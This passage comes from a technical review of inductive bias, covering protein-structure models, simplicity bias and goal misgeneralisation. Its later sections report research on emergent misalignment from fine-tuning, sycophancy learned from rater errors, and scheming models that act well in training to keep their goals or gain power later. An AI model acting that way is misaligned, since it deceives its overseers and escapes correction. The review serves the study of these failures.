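If an error did concern rotation, the quality of a prediction would depend on the orientation in which the model generated it. Abramson and colleagues do not mention this problem among the model's limitations. Ranking the 25 samples would partly hide it, because they start from different noise and can end up in different orientations.

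### SimpleFold

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, removed much more of AlphaFold's structure. Their model, built at Apple, consists of standard transformer layers and has no pair representation and no search for related sequences. It takes its information about the protein from ESM2, a language model trained on protein sequences. In training, the program draws a structure x and random noise ε and mixes them as

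xₜ = tx + (1 − t)ε,

where t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished structure. The transformer learns to predict x − ε, the direction from the noise to the structure. Random rotations of the training structures teach it the symmetry. A second term in the loss compares distances between nearby atoms. Mirror images have the same distances, so the model can learn handedness only from the first term.

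Wang and colleagues tested models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on 70 proteins from CASP14 and 183 from the easier CAMEO22 set. The TM-score measures how well the overall shape of a predicted structure matches the real one, with 1 for a perfect match.

| Model | Information about the protein | Rotation | Mean TM-score, CASP14 | Mean TM-score, CAMEO22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Related sequences | Built in | 0.845 | 0.863 |
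| ESMFold | Language model | Built in | 0.701 | 0.853 |
| ESMFlow | Language model | Built in | 0.627 | 0.818 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion | Language model | Learned | 0.720 | 0.837 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million | Language model | Learned | 0.611 | 0.803 |

A blog post, *Is attention all you need for protein folding?*, describes SimpleFold as a little less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but much faster. This is fair for CAMEO22, but on CASP14 the accuracy gap is large. AlphaFold 2's use of related sequences probably explains more of that gap than its built-in rotation does, because ESMFold also has rotation built in and scores slightly below SimpleFold on CASP14. ESMFold and SimpleFold both rely on a protein language model, so comparing them is more informative about architecture. Each leads on one benchmark by less than 0.02, and their median scores on CASP14 are identical. SimpleFold's generative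 training also appears to reduce its accuracy on benchmarks that accept only one answer. ESMFlow, for example, which is ESMFold retrained as a generative model, scores lower than ESMFold on both benchmarks.

The same pattern appears in predictions of how proteins flex. Wang and colleagues used 13 measures to compare generated structures with simulations of moving proteins. After further training on such simulations, SimpleFold did better than ESMFlow on eight measures and worse on four. AlphaFlow, a generative version of AlphaFold 2 that uses related sequences, did better than SimpleFold on ten.

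SimpleFold still depends indirectly on built-in symmetry. Its largest model trained on about 9 million structures. About 160,000 came from experiments, and the rest were predicted by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, which both have equivariant layers. SimpleFold shows that a plain transformer can learn folding from millions of good predictions, but leaves open whether it could have learned as much from the experimental structures alone. Jumper and colleagues credited their geometric design with making AlphaFold 2 learn far more efficiently from the limited experimental data.

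### Shapes of small molecules

Conformer generators face a similar problem on a smaller scale. They take a list of a molecule's atoms and bonds and must produce a realistic set of conformers, the stable shapes the molecule can take. When Abramson and colleagues dropped equivariance, they cited a 2023 conformer generator, Molecular Conformer Fields (MCF), as a precedent. Several of the SimpleFold researchers had helped develop MCF.

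*A standard transformer and attention with linear biases for molecular conformer generation* (2025) reviews the results on GEOM-DRUGS, a benchmark of drug-like molecules. An earlier generator without equivariance had long led with an error of 0.69 ångström, and MCF reduced this to 0.39. MCF was unusually large for the field, with 242 million parameters. It did well on recall, which measures whether the generated set covers the known shapes, but only modestly on precision, which measures whether each generated shape is close to a known one.

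An equivariant generator, ET-Flow, then overtook MCF on precision. Hassan, Shenoy and colleagues (2024) report that it also produces more physically valid shapes and is smaller and faster. This is one of the clearer successes for built-in structure, but equivariance was not the only difference. ET-Flow also starts from noise in which bonded atoms tend to lie close together, which gives it information about the molecule that ordinary noise lacks.

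A fairer test keeps the rest of the model fixed and changes only how it handles rotation. *Sampling 3D Molecular Conformers with Diffusion Transformers* (2025) does this by swapping the attention blocks in a transformer. Exact equivariance could improve the results but required significantly more computation. Simpler attention remained competitive and was easier to scale up, and several versions of the model matched or exceeded the best published precision. For conformers, then, building in rotation seems useful, but a designer could use the extra computation for a larger model instead.

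## The preference of neural networks for simple functions

When the designers of AlphaFold 3 removed the built-in handling of rotation, they enlarged the model's hypothesis class and left more of the choice between functions to training. The hypothesis class of most large networks excludes almost no functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) describes an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave the photographs in CIFAR-10 random labels. Networks still learned the labels, and did not take much longer than they did with the true ones.

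A network that can fit random labels usually classifies new photographs well when trained on true labels, even though it could fit those labels and give wrong answers for all other photographs. The guarantee derived earlier for ten-bit strings cannot explain this, because it depends on the number of functions in the class, and a class this large would require more examples than anyone has. The explanation has to be a soft bias, and the best-studied candidate is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to learn functions with short descriptions.

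### Drawing networks at random

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured this preference before training. Their network takes seven bits, passes them through two layers of 40 units, and outputs yes or no. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs and therefore 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible functions, almost all of which the network can represent. They drew the weights at random up to ten billion times and recorded which function each draw produced.

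If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. Instead, some functions appeared again and again. The function in rank r had a probability close to

1/(r · ln 2^128) ≈ 1/(88.7r),

which gives 1.1% for the most common function and 0.0011% for the thousandth. If this formula holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, and half of all draws land on fewer than one in 10^19 of the functions. Ten billion draws can reveal only the first eight or so of those orders, so the rest is extrapolation.

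The common functions were simple. To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function's 128 answers in a fixed order and compressed the resulting string with a Lempel-Ziv method, which splits a string into pieces and saves space where material repeats. Their complexity measure, K, is essentially seven times the number of pieces. Every function with a high probability had a low K. Probability also correlated with the size of the function's smallest logical formula.

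This pattern fits an upper bound,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on the function f. The reasoning comes from coding theory. An efficient code gives the shortest codewords to the likeliest functions and takes about log₂(1/P(f)) bits to name f. Anyone who knows how the network turns weights into functions can work out this code. So f has a description of that length plus c bits, where c is the length of a description of the network. Its shortest description is therefore at most log₂(1/P(f)) + c, which rearranges to P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c). For example, a function that appears once in a million draws has a description of about 20 bits plus c. The constants a and b are there because no program can compute the shortest description, so researchers use a substitute such as the Lempel-Ziv measure.

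The bound implies only that any function with a high probability must be simple. It allows simple functions to be very improbable, so it does not prove that networks are biased. It would hold even if all 2^128 functions were equally likely, because each would have a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ and a description of roughly 128 bits at most. The evidence that probabilities vary so widely comes from the experiment.

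### From random draws to training

Drawing random weights and keeping only the networks that fit the training data would produce some functions more often than others. The argument also assumes that SGD, the standard training method, finds each function about as often as this random sampling would. It needs this assumption because SGD adjusts weights step by step instead of drawing them at random.

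Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this on the seven-bit network with a target of complexity 84 and training sets of 118 inputs. How often two training methods found a given function closely matched its estimated probability, with some scatter. The match was much worse when they assumed a smaller spread for the random weights. Plain SGD failed to fit the data at all, so they used variants. They consider the evidence promising but say the question is still open.

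With this assumption, the preference gives a guarantee about new inputs. Let P(U) be the probability that a network with random weights labels all m training examples correctly. The expected error ε then satisfies, with confidence 1 − δ,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

On 10,000 handwritten digits sorted into two groups, a convolutional network had an error of 2.3%, and the guaranteed upper limit on its error was 13.4%. That limit corresponds to a P(U) of roughly 10⁻⁶²⁰, which is far larger than the average of about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ over all possible labellings of 10,000 images. For CIFAR-10 photographs sorted into two groups, the error was 32.0% and the limit was 48.5%, barely better than guessing. The limit still follows changes in the true error as researchers replace more of the labels with random ones.

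### Weakening the preference

Even if simplicity correlates with good generalisation, some other property of networks could be responsible. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) addressed this by varying the strength of the preference for simple functions. They used a ten-layer network with seven-bit inputs and the tanh activation function, a fixed S-shaped curve that the network applies to each intermediate number. When the initial weights of such a network are large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so similar inputs get unrelated outputs and the preference weakens. This hardly happens in networks with the more common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

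In one experiment, networks were trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested on the other 64. When the standard deviation parameter for the initial weights was 1, the networks generalised well on simple targets. They did much worse on the same targets when it was 8, and poorly on very complex targets at either setting. A learner that picked at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data was no better than chance on the test inputs.

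Mingard and colleagues estimate that even with the larger weights, which weakened the preference for simplicity, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But complex functions are so numerous that together they were still more likely than the simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and a random network is about as likely to have one complexity as another. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the total probability for complexity K grows as 2^(0.2K), so functions of complexity 100 are together 2^16 = 65,536 times as likely as functions of complexity 20.

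Training data shifts this balance by ruling out functions that make errors on it. As in the ten-bit guarantee, a function with error rate ε fits all m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. Mingard and colleagues multiplied this probability by the measured preference to predict the complexity of the functions that training would find. The predictions matched the trained networks well for both sizes of initial weights. Because the calculation uses no details of the training process, this match is the best evidence that larger initial weights are harmful because they weaken the preference.

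The network with the stronger preference for simple functions usually learned functions simpler than the target, while the one with the weaker preference usually learned more complex ones. Simplicity bias can therefore cause errors, and it may also affect which goal a model learns when several fit its training data.

Another of their experiments compared this soft bias with a hard constraint, which discarded every function above a maximum complexity. When this limit was below the target's complexity, the learners typically could not fit the training data. When it was above the target's complexity, the error of the random learner grew steadily as the limit rose, while the error of the strongly biased network barely changed because the network seldom learned complex functions anyway.

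On larger problems the evidence is less direct. With 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, test error also rose with the size of the initial weights and with depth. Mingard and colleagues could not calculate full predictions for these networks, so they relied on the resemblance to the seven-bit case. They were also unable to strengthen the preference much. They think simplicity bias helps explain why large networks generalise at all, but they treat why one good network does better than another as a separate question. They expect much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 to come from other biases, including some introduced by the training algorithm.

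### Why transformers resist parity

Parity outputs 1 when its input has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Transformers struggle to learn it on long inputs, even though it has a very short description and a highly regular table of answers. Starting with 0 and appending an inverted copy of the sequence seven times produces all 128 answers for seven-bit inputs. The first three steps give 01, 0110 and 01101001.

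Average sensitivity predicts this difficulty better. The sensitivity of a yes/no function at a given input is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone, and average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs of a given length. Flipping any bit changes parity, so its average sensitivity is 10 on ten bits and 100 on a hundred. A flip can change the majority only when the numbers of zeros and ones are nearly equal, so its average sensitivity is about 2.5 on ten bits and 8 on a hundred.

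Transformers can represent parity. Early impossibility proofs covered only a simplified model in which each attention step selects a single position, and later work constructed transformers with ordinary attention that compute it. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains why parity is nevertheless hard to learn through the loss landscape, which is the training error plotted as a surface over the weights. It proves that a transformer that fits a highly sensitive function on long inputs must be at a very steep minimum, where small changes to the weights can greatly increase the error. Such solutions occupy a tiny part of the space of weights, and training rarely finds them. In the paper's experiments, the surface became steeper for parity as inputs grew longer, but hardly changed for majority.

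For example, if attention spreads evenly over 100 bits, the result is the proportion of ones, which moves in steps of 0.01. To compute majority from this number, later layers have to change their answer only once, just above 0.5, but to compute parity they have to reverse it at each of the 100 steps. That many reversals require finely balanced weights, and a small error in any weight shifts some of the reversals to the wrong place.

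This is formally a soft bias, since parity stays in the hypothesis class, but on long inputs it can have much the same effect as excluding parity. The remedy is to change the task so that the transformer writes out intermediate steps. It can then keep a running parity, where each step depends on only two bits, the previous result and the next input. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) cites Hahn and Rofin's finding that such a chain of thought makes the minimum far less steep. The problem therefore mainly affects answers that a model must give in a single pass.

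Similar trouble can arise wherever one token determines the whole answer. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) makes this comparison for the path-star task, in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model must list the one that ends at a named target. Naming a different target changes the whole answer. The paper also notes that small design details, such as how a transformer rescales its intermediate numbers, can strongly affect whether it learns sensitive functions. The preference for simple functions has benefits too. For example, the paper cites work by Vasudeva and colleagues in which lower sensitivity went together with greater robustness, as expected if small changes to an input seldom change the answer.

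### Whether simplicity explains generalisation

A function with a short description in one language can have a long one in another. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that any preference can count as a preference for simplicity. If a code describes each function f, which has probability P(f), in about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, the most likely functions have the shortest descriptions, whatever those functions are. The Lempel-Ziv measure has a mild form of this problem because it depends on the order in which the inputs are listed. The function "the first bit is 1" gives 64 noes followed by 64 yeses when the inputs are in numerical order, which compresses well, but it looks random when they are scrambled.

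One example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19. A learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). Most people would guess f(x) = x and answer 0, but x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits all three observations and gives 9. Restricting the learner to a small hypothesis class does not determine the prediction, because the two functions belong to different classes of the same size, the 361 functions of the form a₁x + a₀ and the 361 of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. The learner needs some prior reason to prefer one class to the other.

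Without a further assumption, the success of short formulas on a thousand earlier problems gives no reason to expect them to work on the next one. That expectation is another inference from the observed to the unobserved, and Ebtekar and colleagues show that the no-free-lunch argument applies to it in the same way. They extend the point to evolution. If a population began with equal numbers of creatures computing each possible function, the survivors of three tests would do no better than chance on the fourth.

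Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, object that the word "simplicity" has changed its meaning. In classical learning theory it describes a whole hypothesis class, and a theorem links it to generalisation: the smaller the class's capacity to fit arbitrary data, the closer the training error is to the true error. The guarantee of 107 examples for the 2,048 order-blind functions is of this kind, and it would hold for any other 2,048 functions, however complex, as long as they included the target. The newer explanations call an individual function simple because it has a short description or small weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects such properties to generalisation, and that calling them "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like an established principle.

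The guarantee based on P(U) does not fully answer them. The theorem connects a network's preferences to its error, but it holds for any preference fixed before the data arrives, including a preference for complicated functions. It guarantees a low error only if the actual labels are probable under that preference, so its usefulness depends on how well the network's preference matches the data.

The experiments answer the objection that "simple" only restates that the bias works, because researchers could measure the bias, weaken it and use it to make predictions. Valle Pérez and colleagues counted functions before choosing any target, and scored their complexity with a compression program that had no information about the task. Random networks could have produced mostly complex functions, and Mingard and colleagues found roughly that when the initial weights were large. They could then predict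 how networks with each preference would generalise.

This does not explain why real-world target functions suit the preference. Valle Pérez and colleagues think there are many reasons to expect real-world functions to be structured, but say it is unclear which measure best captures that structure. Mingard and colleagues suggest using the success of networks to infer the structure of nature. That inference is legitimate, but using it to justify the preference would be circular. Parity also shows that the everyday meaning of "simple" can mislead. "Low sensitivity" is a less familiar description but better predicts what transformers learn.

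Ebtekar and colleagues propose replacing simplicity with accessibility, so that a learner favours whatever has a short description given all the information it already has. For example, the title is enough to specify *Hamlet* for someone with a copy of the play, while anyone else needs the full text. They prove that Solomonoff induction with access to such information can do worse than a rival predictor only to the extent that the rival's code already contains information about the data. This gives a reason to choose one description language over another, although the choice varies with the learner. No computer can run this ideal form of induction, and they call the evidence that current AI systems approximate it preliminary.

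### Biases tuned to particular tasks

If the match between network and data matters, changing the network to suit a data set should improve learning. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* tests this by replacing a transformer's fixed activation functions with adjustable functions made of straight segments. The researchers first train several networks on one task while tuning one shared set of these functions, so that the functions cannot adapt to any one network's weights. They then freeze the functions, discard the weights, and train a new network from scratch on the same task or a different one.

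The gains were large on small algorithmic tasks. Tuned networks learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic with remainders two to three times as fast as the standard transformer. (Parity is related to arithmetic with remainders, since it is addition in which only the remainder after division by 2 counts.) In a copying task, the standard transformer trained on sequences of up to 10 tokens failed completely on longer ones. A version that encoded positions differently did somewhat better, and tuned curves improved it further, though the tuning had used sequences of up to 15 tokens. Few of these benefits carried over to other tasks, where many of the tuned designs did worse than a standard transformer.

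For natural language and computer code, the same method gave smaller gains that transferred more easily. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* by training more than 6,000 language models on seven data sets, including web text, children's stories, Java code and mathematics questions. The new networks inherited only the 128 numbers that define two curves. Curves tuned for a data set improved learning on all seven.

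Curves tuned on natural language usually helped with code and did about as well as the standard ones on mathematics. Curves tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard ones on language and code, and most did not transfer even between types of mathematics question. Tuned curves raised accuracy by 1.3% when Teney and colleagues trained one model on all 56 question types, and by 3.5% to 7.5% when they trained models on a single type. Tuning the curves on text with its tokens in scrambled order gave very poor results, so the useful information lies in the structure of the text, not only in how often each word occurs.

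These results qualify the claim by Goldblum and colleagues that one bias can serve many tasks. The standard transformer appears to be a good compromise for text and code, where tuning adds little, but a poor one for exact computation. The results also show that a network's preferences depend on details as small as the shape of its activation function, consistent with the difference between tanh and ReLU in the seven-bit experiments.

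The practical value of tuning activation functions is less certain. Standard ones run faster, and tuning takes extra training. Teney and colleagues tested language models with only 40 to 120 million parameters, and mostly measured how well the models predicted text rather than how well they performed useful tasks. A general-purpose model also has to learn language, code and mathematics together, and nobody has yet shown how to give it a different bias for each.

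## Which goal a model learns when several fit the training data

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it to test which goal a network learns when two goals earn the same reward. They trained an agent, a program that chooses the character's moves, by reinforcement learning, which makes moves that lead to reward more likely. Only the coin gave a reward, but it lay at the right-hand end of all 100,000 training levels, so an agent that moved right earned as much as one that went for the coin.

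When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but did not pursue the intended goal. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck.

An agent that runs right will often touch the coin by accident, so its success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on *CoinRun* in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The 3.63-percentage-point difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters. In one level, the agent kept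 jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent hit the coin slightly more often than that, so the coin may have had a small influence on its behavior.

### What the agents learned instead

The agent's goal might have been to reach the wall at the end of the level rather than to move right, since both fit its behaviour. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

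The training method also produces a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall and did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. The critic and the component that chooses moves share most of their layers and were trained on the same levels, yet they learned different substitutes for the coin.

In another game, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Langosco and colleagues then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in the training levels made colour matter more than shape, so the choice came from the agent's inductive bias.

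An agent can learn a substitute goal even if that goal does not match the reward perfectly. In a third game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them. Langosco and colleagues expect such substitutes to be easier to learn than the intended goal because they depend on simpler features or give the agent more frequent signs of progress.

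### How much variety corrects the goal

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and randomizing it in more levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere.

Other games need more variety in training before an agent learns the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

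A designer can also train the agent more often on the few levels that distinguish two goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) selects training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. In a game where the agent should find cheese, an agent that heads for the corner has high regret wherever the cheese lies elsewhere, so the method picks those levels more often. Agents trained with every regret-based method tested in this game learned the right goal when only 1% of the available levels distinguished it from the wrong one.

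Armstrong and colleagues instead asked a person to choose between the goals. Their algorithm used 50 levels with randomly placed coins and no rewards to produce two candidate reward functions that both fit the original training levels. A person picked the right one from a pair of example images. After further training with that function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes these results hard to check.

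### Language models trained on bad answers

Language models can also learn a much broader rule than their training examples seem to call for. In the first example, described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then behaved badly on a wide range of questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Persona Features* reproduced this and found the same effect after fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and four other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

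A training set of bad medical advice fits at least two rules, "give bad answers to medical questions" and "give bad answers". Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the first results came out had not expected models to learn the second, broader rule.

The same group investigated why this happens in a research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, their model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects did not limit the bad answers to medicine. The broad misalignment appeared even when bad medical advice made up just a sixth of the data, and the group could eliminate it only by diluting the bad advice so much that the model gave bad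 medical answers less than 5% of the time.

They obtained the narrow solution by penalizing the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence only on questions outside medicine. This divergence measures how far the model's answer probabilities move from those of the original model. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. With a weaker penalty, a model could appear just as narrow, but scaling up the changes from fine-tuning brought the broad misalignment back. The model had evidently learned the broad rule, but too weakly for the test to detect.

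The researchers then compared the narrow and broad solutions in two ways. By efficiency they mean reaching a low training loss with small changes to the model. They scaled each solution's changes up and down and found that the narrow one typically needed larger changes to reach its best loss, which was still higher than the broad one's. To measure stability, they mixed random noise into the changes,

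x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where x is the learned change, y is noise at right angles to it, and ε sets the amount of noise. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster at every noise level. And when they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became broadly misaligned.

Oddly, the broad rule fits medical examples better than a rule made for them. In the discussion below the post, a co-author suggested that a narrow model has to recognise medical questions and incurs a large loss when it fails to. Suppose a broad model always gives the training answer a probability of 0.9, for a loss of −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105. A narrow model gives it 0.95 on the 98% of questions it recognises as medical and 0.01 on the rest. Its average loss is 0.98 × 0.051 + 0.02 × 4.605 ≈ 0.142, which is higher, although it does better on nearly every question. A reader objected that language models are very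 good at telling when a question is medical. Another pointed out that GPT-4o had written the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, so the model trained on it may simply have learned that instruction.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues' *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) supports part of this account. They tried various learning schedules to steer fine-tuning towards a different solution, but found no strong runs that were better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. They could also use the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned it would be on particular questions afterwards, which suggests that the outcome depends on what the model has already learned.

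The size and robustness of the effect are less certain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to minor properties of the data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Once the lengths matched, models could go back and forth between aligned and misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that measured rates of misalignment for the same answers change substantially with the judge and the scoring threshold, and describes the cause of the broad generalisation as unresolved.

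### A formula for the choice

Bayesian statistics gives a precise account of how a learner could choose between solutions. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every setting of a network's weights and raises or lowers it according to how well that setting predicts the data. A solution is a region of settings that behave alike. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply a result from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe. For large n, the learner prefers the solution with the smallest free energy,

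F = nL + λ ln n.

Here n is the number of examples, L is the solution's average loss on them, and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures the solution's complexity by how precisely training has to set the weights. The volume of weight settings with a loss within ε of the solution's minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. Halving ε therefore divides the volume by 2^λ, which is about a thousand for λ = 10 and about 10^15 for λ = 50.

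A parameter setting with loss L gives the data a probability of e^(−nL), where n is the number of examples. Most of a solution's probability comes from settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum, and these fill a volume of about n^(−λ). The solution's total probability is therefore about e^(−nL) n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is the formula nL + λ ln n.

Suppose a wrong solution has a loss of 0.01 and a λ of 10, while the right one has a loss of 0 and a λ of 50.

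| Examples | Wrong solution: 0.01n + 10 ln n | Right solution: 50 ln n |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79 | 345 |
| 10,000 | 192 | 461 |
| 42,600 | 533 | 533 |
| 100,000 | 1,115 | 576 |

The wrong solution is more probable until about 42,600 examples. Because free energy is a logarithm, the odds change sharply around that point. They are about 10^49 to 1 for the wrong solution at 30,000 examples and about 10^29 to 1 for the right one at 50,000. The formula leaves out smaller terms, which could move the crossover.

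The wrong solution could have an average loss of 0.01 if it fails on one example in a hundred, with a loss of 1 each time. If it fails on only one in a thousand, the learner needs about 527,000 examples before it selects the right solution. If both solutions fit perfectly, the learner selects the simpler one regardless of the number of examples, and the simpler solution's advantage grows with more data. This matches CoinRun, where moving right and seeking the coin earned the same reward in every original level. More levels of the same kind could not have helped, but a few with the coin elsewhere penalized the wrong goal.

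For the model trained on bad medical advice, both terms of the formula seem to favour the broad rule. The broad rule had the lower loss, and its tolerance of noise suggests a lower λ, though λ was not measured.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues see a general problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a model that follows them accurately may have a high λ. Even if this model fits the training data better than any other, training on limited data can still favor a cruder model that follows those values on most examples.

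### How far this applies to gradient training

Like the guarantee based on randomly drawn networks, the formula applies to gradient training only if such training favours the same solutions as a Bayesian learner. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call this match "a hypothesis rather than a theorem", and experiments so far partly support it.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the formula to reinforcement learning, with regret in place of loss. They trained 25 networks to guide a mouse to cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. The cheese was in a random place in 60% of episodes and in the top left corner in the rest. Training typically passed through three stages:

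- The mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. The average estimate of λ was 28.
- It headed for the corner, but passed through the cheese if that lay on the way. The average λ was 126.
- It went straight to the cheese. The average λ was 329.

Regret fell sharply at each change of stage, as the theory predicts. If training had stopped in the second stage, the mouse would have missed any cheese below it or to its right. Elliott and colleagues describe goal misgeneralisation as "arguably" an example of this trade-off. They chose training settings in which all three stages usually appear, but the second stage never occurred with some other settings. Their proof also needs an extra condition for suboptimal policies, and a policy with the wrong goal is normally suboptimal.

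Wang and Murfet tested whether they could use λ to control which rule a network learns. Their networks had to decide whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network could therefore fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. On the omitted strings, a network that checks nesting is almost always right, while one that counts is almost always wrong.

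The 100 networks trained on the original data averaged 31% accuracy on the omitted strings, and most had learned to count. Wang and Murfet then added strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. The counting and nesting rules both reject these strings, but measurements had shown that these strings raise λ for the nesting rule. All 100 new networks learned to count, and the average accuracy fell to 0.4%. Adding a different set of strings, intended to favour nesting, raised the average to 49.7%.

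The added strings changed the outcome without ruling out either rule, which is good evidence that λ affects gradient training. Two details fit less well. The strings that favoured nesting were supposed to raise λ for counting, but they lowered it for both rules, and more for nesting. Also, networks trained on the original data did not all learn the same rule. With equal losses and n examples, a difference of 1 in λ gives the simpler rule odds of roughly n to 1, so a Bayesian learner with 100,000 examples would almost always choose the same rule. The starting weights and the order of the examples evidently also matter in real training.

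### Errors in human feedback

A preference for simple solutions can also help developers. Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers, and raters make mistakes. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, describe the hope that the simplest rule that roughly fits the ratings is the one the developers intended. A model that already understands the task might then learn that rule and ignore the mistakes.

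They cite experiments by Burns and colleagues (2023), who trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models corrected some of the weaker models' errors without seeing the true answers. They did so more reliably after extra training on unlabelled text related to the task. This supports the idea that a model learns the intended rule more easily if it already represents the relevant concepts.

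This works best for random errors, because a model can fit them only by memorising each one, which adds to its complexity. A systematic error can be described by one short rule. For example, raters may tend to prefer answers that agree with them, which teaches sycophancy. If adding this rule raises λ by 5 and lowers the loss on the ratings by 0.02, the formula favours the sycophantic model after about 1,900 examples. Further ratings with the same error strengthen that preference.

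Harris and colleagues try to remove such errors by describing the evaluator in the prompt. In one experiment, a language model judged whether a user's answer to an addition problem was correct, and the training reward partly favoured agreeing with wrong answers. Each training prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. The test prompt described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, a description the model had never seen in training. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average across nine training runs, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without these descriptions. The method worked in six of the nine runs and failed in the other three.

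### The dispute over scheming

A scheming model behaves well in training for the sake of some other goal, so that training does not change that goal or so that the model gains power later. To do this, it would have to know that it is in training. Like the two goals in CoinRun, scheming and sincere good behaviour could earn the same reward in every training example. But a schemer could also pass tests designed to expose it, whereas moving the coin was enough to reveal the CoinRun agent's goal.

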